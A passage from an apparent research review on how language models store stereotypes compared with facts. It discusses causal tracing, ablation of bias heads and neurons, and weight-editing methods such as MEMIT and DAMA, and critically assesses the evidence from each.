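The heuristic group combines two different kinds of guess. A model might answer "Canada" because that word often follows "has a citizenship of", in which case it would give the same answer for almost any subject. This guess reflects a base rate in the training text rather than a stereotype about a group. A model might also guess that someone with a Japanese-sounding name is a citizen of Japan, which is a demographic stereotype. Only these name-bias cases bear directly on where models store stereotypes.

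The results were less clear-cut when Saynova and colleagues analysed these cases separately. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject clearly raised the probability of prompt-biased answers, presumably because the subject had been competing with the prompt, but slightly lowered the probability of name-biased answers. These effects partly cancel out in the combined group, so the finding that heuristic answers hardly depend on the subject mainly describes prompt bias. The traces also differed: the importance of the last token relative to the last subject token was greater for prompt bias than for name bias.

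The small effect for name bias is still puzzling. If the model predicts "Japan" because of the name "Hirashima Hideyoshi", information from the name must reach the last token. It may have passed through the words between the name and the end of the prompt. Each test also blocked only 9 of the 48 layers, so the information could have reached the last token through the others. Saynova and colleagues say that explaining these small effects needs a deeper analysis.

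Extraction patterns were similar for both kinds of bias, and the answer appeared in MLP outputs at the last token. This is the best evidence from PRISM that name stereotypes are processed differently from recalled facts. But an MLP that produces "Japan" at the end of a prompt may only be converting a nationality that an earlier layer derived from the name into a country name.

### Confidence and familiarity

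The PRISM groups for fact recall and heuristics also differ in how familiar their subjects are. Exact recall requires a well-known subject, while the heuristic cases use subjects absent from the model's training data. If the weights store nothing about a name, the MLP layers at that name have little to retrieve, whether or not the answer is a stereotype.

Confidence could also explain part of the difference. PRISM measures confidence by counting how many paraphrases produce an answer, but two equally consistent answers can have very different probabilities. The main results use the highest-probability predictions in each group. When Saynova and colleagues traced the lowest-probability ones, the last token became more important. They say this may reflect a flaw in how they detect confidence, or a real difference in how models produce low-probability answers.

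*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the confidence explanation. It traced facts in four models, including diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. High-confidence facts tended to have sharper sites. To account for this, the paper compared the two types of model on similarly confident predictions, and the peak was still weaker in the diffusion models. Comparing exact recall and name bias at similar confidence would show how much of PRISM's contrast depends on confidence.

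The case for familiarity is stronger. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual prompts. They divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the output changed. Some wrong answers relied on a strong association with the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. Others had little connection to the subject, such as Portland given as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston.

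Llama 3 produced wrong answers based on an association through nearly the same internal process as correct facts. Corrupting the subject's state or the last token's state had similar effects on both, but much weaker effects on wrong answers that were not based on an association. A probe at the last token distinguished these other errors from correct facts with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.69 when distinguishing association-based errors from correct facts.

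The kind of answer the model gave depended largely on how familiar the subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unconnected errors. For the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 14% were errors based on an association and 34% were unconnected errors. How the model produces an answer seems to depend on whether it has learned something about the subject, rather than on whether the answer is true.

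This result has two weaknesses as evidence about stereotypes. First, Cheang and colleagues used attention to define the groups, so part of the similarity in attention follows from the definition, although the tests on the subject and last-token states do not have this problem. Second, an association between Obama and Chicago concerns one man, so it is closer to a mistaken entity fact than to a belief about a group.

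Page views are also an imperfect measure of what a model has memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict what the models have memorised. Models generally gave the memorised answer more often for frequently mentioned subjects, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. A threshold based on page views might therefore sort facts less well in larger models.

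These newer experiments do not repeat the comparison between facts and name stereotypes, which still relies on results from GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 (2023). The contrast might differ in Qwen models, where Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger role in recalling facts.

If familiarity explains the contrast, the contrast shouldn't appear for "nurse", because the word is common in training text and a model can learn many associations with it. Occupational stereotypes should then follow much the same route as facts about famous people, which fits their similar traces in GPT-J. Stereotypes inferred from an unfamiliar name may work differently from those attached to a familiar word.

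### Comparing "lifeguard" with "king"

A study of occupations and other words for people avoids some of these problems, because all its subjects are ordinary words and the possible answers are always "he" and "she". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, wanted to separate the factual gender of a word from its stereotypical gender. They used human ratings of professions collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Each word has a stereotype score x_s and a factual score x_f, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). For prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", they fitted a regression:

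y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

Here y is P(he) − P(she). The coefficient a_s measures how strongly the model's choice follows the stereotype, and a_f measures how strongly it follows the word's meaning. The constant b captures a general preference for "he" that doesn't depend on the profession.

In LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the original Llama models, a_s was 0.235, a_f was 0.320 and b was 0.072. "Lifeguard" has no factual gender (x_f = 0) but a male stereotype (x_s = 0.6), so the formula predicts

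y = 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.320 × 0 + 0.072 = 0.213

or a lead of about 21 percentage points for "he". In one prompt the actual lead was 15 points. The paper gives no scores for "king", but if its factual score were 1 and its stereotype score 0, the prediction would be 0.320 + 0.072 = 0.392. A word's meaning had a larger coefficient than its stereotype in all four sizes of LLaMA.

The formula accounts for only about half of the variation between prompts in the 7B model. For a word with no factual gender, it predicts a lead for "she" of at most 16 points, but after "The nurse laughed because", the model gave "she" 39% and "he" 4%, a lead of 35 points.

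To trace the two signals, Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise to the profession, restored one MLP output at a time and fitted the regression again for each layer and token position. If restoring an output brings back the influence of stereotypes, a_s rises, and if it brings back the influence of word meaning, a_f rises. This method has an advantage over Cai and colleagues' tracing of the absolute gap between "he" and "she", because b absorbs a general shift towards either pronoun.

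Both signals appeared in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and again in layers 18 to 25 of 32 at the last token, where the MLPs carried less information about factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose upper layers for their weight edit partly for this reason. The larger models showed a similar pattern at similar relative depths. In the very last layers of the 7B model, the coefficients were slightly negative, so those MLPs weakly counteracted the gender signals.

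For familiar words, stereotypes and factual gender start at roughly the same site, as the same-store view predicts. The upper layers separate them somewhat, which gives limited support to the other-sites view. PRISM also found that late MLPs at the last token matter for stereotyped answers. But Prakash and Lee almost never reversed a pronoun by patching late MLPs, so these layers may adjust the strength of a preference without determining its direction.

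The upper MLPs also may not store the stereotype. In the clean run, attention has already carried information from the profession to the last token, so an MLP output restored there is partly a response to that information. When Limisiewicz and colleagues restored attention outputs or whole layers instead, the effects were spread over more layers and tokens. They interpret this as bias passed on from the MLPs, but the stereotype could also be stored partly in attention.

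The comparison is also limited because the gender of "king" is not a fact about an entity. Results for named people might differ, as they did in Christ and colleagues' linear readouts.

### The connections needed for each relation

Yao and colleagues looked for the connections in GPT-2 medium that each factual or bias relation needs. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLPs, with a connection from each component to the later ones that read its output. They set one connection at a time to zero and removed it permanently if the log probability of the expected answer fell by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections formed a "knowledge circuit" for that relation.

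They tested each circuit by running it without the rest of the model and checking whether the expected answer was among the top ten predictions (Hit@10). The table gives the results on test items for the four factual and four bias relations, which come from the dataset by Hernandez and colleagues.

| Relation | Type | Connections | Hit@10, full model | Hit@10, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
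| Country and capital | fact | 451 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country and language | fact | 329 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark and country | fact | 278 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person and native language | fact | 92 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Name and religion | bias | 423 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Occupation and age | bias | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name and birthplace | bias | 276 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Occupation and gender | bias | 226 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

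The bias circuits had 335 connections on average and the factual ones 288. We might expect a larger gap if stereotypes were much more widely distributed than facts. Even this gap exists only because the circuit for native languages is unusually small, as the other three factual circuits average 353. Circuit size also depends on the removal threshold, and Yao and colleagues tried three thresholds to find a suitable size for each kind of knowledge, so the counts are not good evidence that either type is more spread out.

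Hit@10 is a particularly weak test of gender stereotypes. "He" and "she" are both common words that fit many sentences about a person, so both can be in the top ten whatever gender the model associates with the occupation. In the LLaMA example above, both were among the five most likely words after "The nurse laughed because", so either would pass a top-ten test, even though "she" was about ten times as likely as "he". The full model's perfect score for occupation and gender may therefore show only that it predicted a word for a man or a woman. Measuring the gap between the two probabilities would test the stereotype directly.

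For capitals, by contrast, a random city is unlikely to reach the top ten, so a hit is much more informative. The full model's score of zero on capitals is odd, because the paper also reports that all 24 capitals in the dataset passed this test. The sets of bias items were also tiny, and Yao and colleagues had to divide them between building the circuit and testing it.

The heads that the circuits share are more informative than the circuits' sizes. In GPT-2 medium, head 12 in layer 21 was important both for recalling which country a city is in and for guessing a country from a person's name. It also appeared in the circuit for the languages of countries. Yao and colleagues suggest that such heads handle a topic, here countries, rather than a single relation. In TinyLlama, one head was also among the important components for both a factual and a bias relation, but in GPT-2 large the components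 listed for the two kinds of relation did not overlap.

A shared head shows that a model can use some of the same components to produce a fact and a stereotype. It doesn't show that the model stores them together, because a head in layer 21 of 24 could be copying country information that came from different earlier layers in each case.

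## Evidence from switching off neurons, heads and connections

If a model stores a stereotype in a few components, switching those off should remove the stereotype and leave most other abilities intact. If the stereotype is spread across the network, switching off any small set of components should make little difference. The results so far fit neither prediction well. Researchers have found heads, neurons and connections whose removal lowers a measure of bias, but these sets are often large and can change with the wording of the prompt. Removing them can also damage a model so much that its answers look fairer than they are.

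### Where the idea of bias heads comes from

The claim that a small part of the network carries gender bias comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). They measured bias in GPT-2 as a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would have had with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. A relatively small number of components accounted for much of the effect.

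This is activation patching, not ablation, and the inserted value comes from a word with factual gender. So a component that passes on any person's gender would score well, even if it has nothing to do with stereotypes.

Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) also concluded in *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* that a small subset of heads is mainly responsible for encoding stereotypes, and proposed removing those heads to reduce bias. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, the subset was the 15% to 30% of heads that most helped a probe recognise stereotypes. In a model with 144 heads, such as the smaller BERT, that would be 22 to 43 heads.

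Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, scored each head by how much a measure of biased word associations would change if the head's output were turned down. Most heads in BERT and GPT-2 scored close to zero and a few scored much higher, but the biased heads appeared in every layer. Masking a small set of them lowered the bias with little harm to language modelling, which suggests that bias is concentrated in a few heads.

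### How many connections have to go

Later studies ranked the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 with a version of attribution patching. For prompts such as "Afghan people are so", they added up the probabilities of the positive words among the model's ten most likely continuations, and for prompts about professions, they added up those of male-associated words. They corrupted a connection by replacing its value with the one from a prompt about "Emirati people" or a "broadcaster", for which the models showed little bias.

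They describe bias as highly localised in a few layers: layers 2 to 6 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, mainly five of 36 layers in GPT-2 Large (some in the lower half and some near the top), and layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 in Llama 2, which is 14 of 32. Switching off the top 40% of ranked connections was enough to cut the bias measure by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, but GPT-2 Large needed 60%, and these are large shares for a supposedly local mechanism.

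Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, reported much sharper concentration for a different bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They used 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". In most cases, removing the top 5% of connections lowered the attribution score by about 90% or more. But they used the same score to rank the connections, so the ranking method partly explains the steep fall.

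The effect on the models' measured bias was much smaller. The table shows how far the bias fell when Prama and colleagues corrupted the top 1% of connections, compared with corrupting the same number of random ones.

| Model | Top-ranked connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

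The top-ranked connections clearly matter more than random ones. But most of the bias remained, and corrupting ten times as many connections in Llama 2 raised the reduction to only 27.0%.

The reverse test, which kept only the top 30 connections, gave a similar result. The score for positive continuations about "we" differed from the full model's by 61% to 86% of its original value, depending on the model, so 30 connections are far from enough to reproduce the behaviour.

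Prama and colleagues also found the most important connections in different layers, around 8 and 9 in GPT-2 Small and 16 to 23 in Llama 2, well above most of the layers that Chandna and colleagues identified in the same models. A preference for "we" over "they" is not a stereotype in the sense used here, because it attaches no particular trait to a group. These differences suggest that "bias" covers too many things to have one location in a network.

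### Neurons that matter to a probe but not to the output

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* tested the attention and MLP features it had ranked in GPT-2 Small, which came from every layer. The thesis switched off the 100 highest-ranked features of each type, and of the embeddings, one at a time. On average, the likelihood of the stereotyped word fell by 0.01% to 0.03%, and between 41% and 51% of the ablations made it more likely. (The largest single reduction is 0.71% in the results table but 2.38% in the text.)

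The ranking may be part of the problem. It divides a feature's activation on a stereotyped word by its activation on other words, so a feature can score very high just because the second activation is close to zero. One feature had a ratio above 700,000.

The thesis also reports a second experiment with a better method for selecting neurons. A probe was trained on attention outputs to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites, and the roughly 400 neurons it relied on most were selected. Removing roughly 5% of the neurons reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But switching off the selected neurons in GPT-2 itself only lowered the share of StereoSet pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype from 55.97% to 55.85%, where 50% means no preference. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share fell from 58.22% to 57.68%.

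The thesis suggests that many components contribute to a shared bias direction in the residual stream, so the rest still carry the signal when some are removed. A probe on the embeddings alone reached 73% accuracy, about as well as the probe on the attention outputs did. But the experiment removed only neurons in attention heads, leaving every MLP layer intact, including the early ones that causal tracing points to.

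*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* did test MLP neurons, and found much larger effects. It chose neurons with IG², a measure of how much a neuron's activation widens the gap between a stereotyped and a less stereotyped answer. Switching them off lowered bias scores by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Switching off neurons chosen instead for how selectively they respond to biased text lowered the scores by only 20%, 5% and 1%, respectively.

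These results are the best evidence in this group that a limited set of neurons affects stereotyped answers. Random neurons from the same layers would have been a stricter comparison, because most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, where changes affect the output almost directly. A neuron there may control which answer the model gives without storing the association behind it.

### Components that change with the prompt and the model

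If a model keeps its stereotypes in one place, mostly the same connections should matter when a prompt is reworded. For gender, Chandna and colleagues found substantial overlap between the important connections for a prompt about a doctor everyone scolded and those for a prompt about a doctor everyone praised. For nationality, they found very little overlap between "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", even though the two mean nearly the same thing. Gender and nationality had almost no important connections in common.

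They also continued training the models on Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test prompts. The measured bias stayed the same, but the set of important connections changed noticeably. Prama and colleagues repeated this with their own prompts and compared the top 300 connections before and after. GPT-2 Small kept about 90% of them and Llama 3 about half. In Llama 2, only 2% of the connections for positive continuations about "we" remained.

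Training intended to remove the bias changed the top connections just as unevenly. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of them, while Llama 3 kept none of its top connections for "we". A model's top-ranked connections can therefore change while its bias stays the same, and training against the bias can have little effect on them.

Bias neurons also differ between languages. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* selected 500 neurons for each language and found that pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. Different kinds of bias within a model shared more of their neurons, from 11.4% to 80.8%.

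The cut-off could cause some of this instability. If thousands of connections have similar scores, small changes will alter their ranking and produce a different top 300 even though the mechanism is nearly the same. Neither connection study tracked entity facts through the same fine-tuning, so the results don't show that stereotypes are less stable than facts.

### Damage to other abilities

Chandna and colleagues also tested whether corrupting connections linked to bias harmed entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and judgments of whether sentences are grammatical. Corrupting the top 400 connections for nationality bias in GPT-2 Small lowered the bias by 35.9%, but it lowered performance on entity recognition by 20.4% and on grammar judgments by 22.6%. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a connection that carries the word "Afghan" forward could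 contribute to both a stereotype and the recognition of a nationality.

The damage was sometimes smaller. For the reworded nationality prompts in Llama 2, corrupting 3,000 connections lowered bias by 35.4% and changed the grammar and entity recognition scores by only 0.01%. In the same model, gender bias fell by 25% to 29%, grammar scores by 6% to 7% and entity recognition scores by 4% to 6%. In GPT-2 Large, corrupting one set of bias connections increased the bias by 8.9%.

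Prama and colleagues also report that bias connections are entangled with general language ability, but their comparison with random connections weakens that claim. Corrupting 1% of Llama 2's connections lowered its score for choosing sensible sentence endings by 64.2% when they were bias connections and by 65.6% when they were random ones. Its score for judging grammar fell by 18.2% and 16.4%, respectively. Corrupting that many connections seems to harm the model regardless of which ones they are.

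Switching off the multilingual neurons reduced bias most in Llama, whose accuracy on knowledge questions also fell most, from 53.5% to 43.2%. Gemma lost 4.4 percentage points and Olmo 1.5. Olmo's 26% reduction in bias is the hardest to explain as general damage, because its accuracy fell so little.

### An audit of bias heads

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines how researchers select bias heads and what happens when those heads are switched off. It audits DiffHeads, a method published the same year. DiffHeads collects a model's answers to questions that invite stereotyping, sorts them into fair and unfair, and gives each head a score for each group. It then switches off the heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

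Alam tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, asked under a role-play persona. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined or hedged. Alam used 60 questions to select heads and another 80 for the test. As in the original work, the models gave far fewer unfair answers when told to think step by step, with the rate falling from 80% to 22.5% in Qwen and from 77.8% to 16.7% in Llama.

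Alam tested whether the head scores simply measured the length of the answer. Refusals tend to be longer than choices, and a map of heads based only on length had a correlation of −0.95 with the fairness map in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama. Alam asked Qwen the same questions with four prompts, including one that demanded a detailed answer and one that demanded a single short sentence. Among the short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score, which ruled out length as the explanation.

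Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation. The score might still track fairness within a single prompt, but unfairness and the naming of a social group coincided in 59 of 60 short answers. A head that only responds to the word "women" would therefore score about the same as one that carries a stereotype about women.

Alam then switched off ten heads in each model. The original method compares each head's output with a reference vector but doesn't specify which layer the vector should come from, so Alam selected heads under two rules. The table shows how each selection changed the rate of unfair answers, which was 76.2% in Qwen and 70.8% in Llama with no heads switched off.

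| Model | Reference vector from | Unfair answers after ablation | Became fair | Became unfair | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | the head's own layer | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen | the final layer | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama | the head's own layer | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | the final layer | 58.2% | excluded | excluded | 25 |

Switching off the supposed bias heads made Qwen significantly more unfair under the own-layer rule (p = 0.016 after correcting for multiple tests). Alam prefers this rule because its scores are more reliable. The other two valid results also moved towards unfairness, but not significantly. Only Llama under the final-layer rule appeared to improve, but Alam excluded that run because the output was broken, with 25 of 80 answers impossible to classify.

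For comparison, Alam removed random sets of ten heads, replacing each selected head with a random one from the same layer, and drew ten such sets per model. Excluding broken runs, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama, so a study with only one random set could have found any rate in those ranges. Removing the selected heads that these sets were matched to gave rates well within the same ranges. Alam did not draw random sets for Qwen's own-layer selection, so it isn't clear whether the significant increase from removing those heads is larger than removing random heads would produce.

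A lack of improvement could also mean that the test was too weak to detect one. To check this, Alam switched off heads that scored highly for refusals but not for unfair answers. In the original selections, this turned 8 refusals in Qwen and 13 in Llama into unfair answers, and no answer changed the other way, so switching off ten heads can have a measurable effect. But switching off Qwen's own-layer "bias heads" had almost the same effect as switching off its refusal heads, so Alam suspects that the method finds heads involved in refusing under either label.

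This also limits what the audit can show about stereotypes, because a model can decline every question and still associate nurses with women. The test also counts any choice of a group as unfair, even one that goes against the stereotype. Refusals depended heavily on the instructions. In a separate test of Qwen, removing the persona cut unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0%. The audit was smaller than the original study, which selected heads with 2,516 questions, and it used models compressed to 4-bit weights. Alam concludes that the method fails to show that bias is in particular heads, which leaves open whether another method could.

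### Broken output can look unbiased

The excluded Llama run shows how ablation can falsely appear to reduce unfairness. Of the 80 answers, 25 could not be classified, and 32 of the remaining 55 were unfair, a rate of 58%. Counting the 25 unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" would lower the rate to 40%. In an earlier test of Qwen, switching off one random set of heads turned 19 unfair answers into apparently fair ones, but 14 of the 19 contained faults such as doubled words. The effect disappeared when Alam dropped the faulty answers.

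Some bias measures make this error easy. The multilingual study used questions that don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Its score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. A model that picks at random among the three options has an accuracy of 1/3 and a b of 1/2, so its score is zero. It would count as perfectly unbiased without understanding the question. Llama kept too much accuracy on the knowledge tests to be answering everything at random, but some of its 85% reduction could still come from damage.

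The measure Chandna and colleagues used for their main ablations has a similar weakness. It sums the probabilities of positive or male-associated words without comparing them with the alternatives, so it also falls if a damaged model starts to predict irrelevant words.

### Backup components can hide a real store

Ablation can also fail to detect a component that normally matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family recalls facts from CounterFact. They measured how much each layer's output directly raises the score of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although replacing the output should have lowered it by at least that much.

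When they removed an attention layer with a large contribution, two changes made up the difference. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the answer's logit, a later one adds 1 and a late MLP subtracts 1.5, for a total of 2.5. After the first layer is switched off, the later one might add 2 and the MLP subtract only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 1, although the removed layer had contributed 3.

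The compensation is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues demonstrated it for facts, not stereotypes, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to facts. If the link from "nurse" to "she" has similar backups, the tiny effects of removing single features from GPT-2 would not rule out an important store. Removing several components together reduces this problem but makes broken output more likely.

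### What ablation shows for facts

Work on bias neurons borrows from earlier work on facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for MLP neurons that they believed store facts, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenges this idea, noting that the earlier key-value research found neurons responding to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in "a". It calls the step from patterns to stored knowledge ambitious. A neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" might respond to Canada, to capital cities or to the grammar of the sentence. The same doubt applies to a bias neuron that raises the probability of "women".

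The strongest ablation results for facts came from Geva and colleagues and from Choe and colleagues, who switched off five or ten layers in a row. Many facts would probably survive smaller ablations, so a stereotype that survives them is not necessarily stored differently from a fact.

Most of the failed attempts to remove stereotypes also targeted attention heads. If MLP layers store stereotypes the same way they store facts about entities, removing a few heads should not erase them. A fair comparison would switch off the same blocks of MLP layers for "nurse" and for Marie Curie, and measure the gap between "he" and "she" in both cases along with the model's general ability, but none of these studies did that.

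Even a clean result would show only that the model needs a component, not that the component stores the association. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic with clock times. Switching off five heads damaged Qwen's answers, and restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. If the heads carried the instruction to add, moving their output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The answer to the addition problem did become more likely, but the increase was slightly larger in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The model needed the heads, but they carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

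## Evidence from editing weights

Weight editing is meant to change a single association and leave the rest of a component intact, whereas switching the component off disables everything it does. ROME and MEMIT can make a model give a different city for the Space Needle by changing one or a few MLP matrices. If the model stores the link from "nurse" to "she" in the same way, these methods should be able to remove it. In practice, they can change the associations of the words they target, but the change often doesn't carry over to other occupations, or even to other wordings of the same sentence. Edits also work in layers where tracing finds little effect, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored an association.

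### How ROME and MEMIT change a matrix

Both methods treat W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a linear memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. ROME changes a fact about the Space Needle in three steps:

1. Run the model on several short texts that contain the name, and average the vectors that enter W at the last subject token. This average is the key k*.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for an output vector v* that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris".
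3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let C be the covariance matrix of the keys in ordinary text, which experimenters estimate from Wikipedia. Then the change to W is

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This matrix has rank one. MEMIT solves a similar least-squares problem for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

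The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key k. The output for k moves in the same direction as the output for k*, but by only a fraction of the amount:

fraction = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This fraction measures how much the two keys overlap, with less weight on features that vary a lot in ordinary text. The weighting protects unrelated facts, but it also limits how far a correction to a stereotype can spread. Suppose the keys for "nurse" and "midwife" each consist of 0.6 of a shared "caring job" feature and 0.8 of a feature specific to the word. Without the weighting, 36% of an edit to "nurse" would reach "midwife". With it, only 6% would if the shared feature has nine times the variance of the specific ones.

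Editing many similar occupations together has a different effect because the least-squares solution can then change the response to the feature they share. If an engineer edited 40 caring jobs at once in this example, an unedited caring job would receive about 71% of the change made to the edited ones. A fact editor should therefore be able to weaken a stereotype generally if it edits enough occupations and their keys overlap.

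Experimenters must also choose what to write in place of the stereotype. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) notes that MEMIT treats knowledge as triplets of subject, relation and object, which restricts it to fairly simple statements. A stereotype has no correct object to insert, so experimenters have used a random pronoun, equal probabilities for "he" and "she", or a whole sentence that contradicts the stereotype, and the choice affects the results.

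### MEMIT and DAMA on LLaMA 7B

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared MEMIT with their own method, DAMA, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights.

DAMA begins much as MEMIT does. It collects the keys at the last token of prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", and finds values that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". But it doesn't write a new value for each key. It finds the directions in the MLP's output that correlate most closely with the gendered values, and removes them for every input:

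W′ = (I − P) W

Here I is the identity matrix and P projects a vector onto the directions to be removed. The edit builds concept erasure into the weights. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, it removed 256 of the 4,096 output dimensions in each of layers 21 to 29.

The first two columns of the results table are the regression coefficients a_s and a_f from the tracing experiment, which measure how strongly pronouns follow a profession's stereotype and its factual gender. The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences whose pronouns fit a stereotype and those whose pronouns go against it. The StereoSet score is again the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, here only for gender. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

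| Model | Stereotype (a_s) | Factual gender (a_f) | WinoBias gap | StereoSet score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 points | 71.9% | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 40.5 points | 72.0% | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 points | 62.9% | 51.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 points | 69.3% | 28.9 |

MEMIT lowered the stereotype coefficient by only 11% and did not improve the other two bias measures. Limisiewicz and colleagues think this is because MEMIT alters specific pairs of keys and values, so editing the training professions does not affect unseen ones. The test for the two coefficients used only unseen professions (all those with factual gender and 20% of the rest), so it measures how far the edit spread. MEMIT may still have worked well on the professions it edited.

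MEMIT was also at a disadvantage because its target was a randomly chosen pronoun, so some edits would have strengthened a stereotype instead of removing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA had the same target and lowered the coefficient by 39%, although LoRA's gradual training may average out random targets better than MEMIT's computed edit does. The choice of layers may matter too. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied MEMIT to nine layers selected by tracing, probably the same nine upper layers that DAMA changed. MEMIT normally edits facts in lower layers, so the experiment didn't test whether stereotypes are stored where facts usually are.

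DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype coefficient, but it also cut the factual-gender coefficient by 88%. Limisiewicz and colleagues had tried to preserve factual gender by keeping words that carry it out of the training prompts. The probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" still fell from 54% to 9%.

Some of this fall may have little to do with gender. After "The nurse laughed because", the original model gave "he" and "she" a combined probability of 43%, and the edited model gave them about 10%. Both coefficients depend on the difference between the two probabilities, so they shrink when both pronouns become less likely. In the example of the boy, "he" was still the third most likely word after the edit and "she" was not in the top five, so the edit had not erased the model's association between "boy" and male.

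The other two measures also show that DAMA did not fully remove gender stereotypes. More than three quarters of the WinoBias gap remained, and the StereoSet score was still far above 50%. Removing gendered directions from nine upper MLP layers can balance the model's predictions of the next pronoun in short prompts but leave stereotypes that affect other tasks.

### A least-squares edit for occupations

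Cai and colleagues got much better results from LSDM, an edit based closely on MEMIT. They applied it to MLP layers 3 to 8 at the last token of the occupation. For each of 299 occupations, they generated 20 biased sentences. The target probabilities for "he" and "she" were equal and had the same total as before, so the edit could not succeed just by making both pronouns less likely.

On the test set of professions, the average gap between the two probabilities fell from 23.4 to 7.5 percentage points in GPT-J and from 24.0 to 5.7 in Llama 7B. Across five models, the gap fell by about two thirds. The paper gives a figure of 71.4%, which doesn't match its results for this test set. The edit did little damage to other abilities. GPT-J's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 69.1% to 68.6%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it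 to 42.9%.

However, Cai and colleagues had edited the same 299 occupations that they used in this test. The sentence templates were new, so the test showed that the edit carried over to new contexts, but not whether it carried over to new occupations. To test that, they used ten occupations that they had classed as gender-neutral and left out of the edit. The models showed some gender bias even for these, and the edit reduced it by about a third. Cai and colleagues describe the method's effect on occupations outside the edited distribution as poor.

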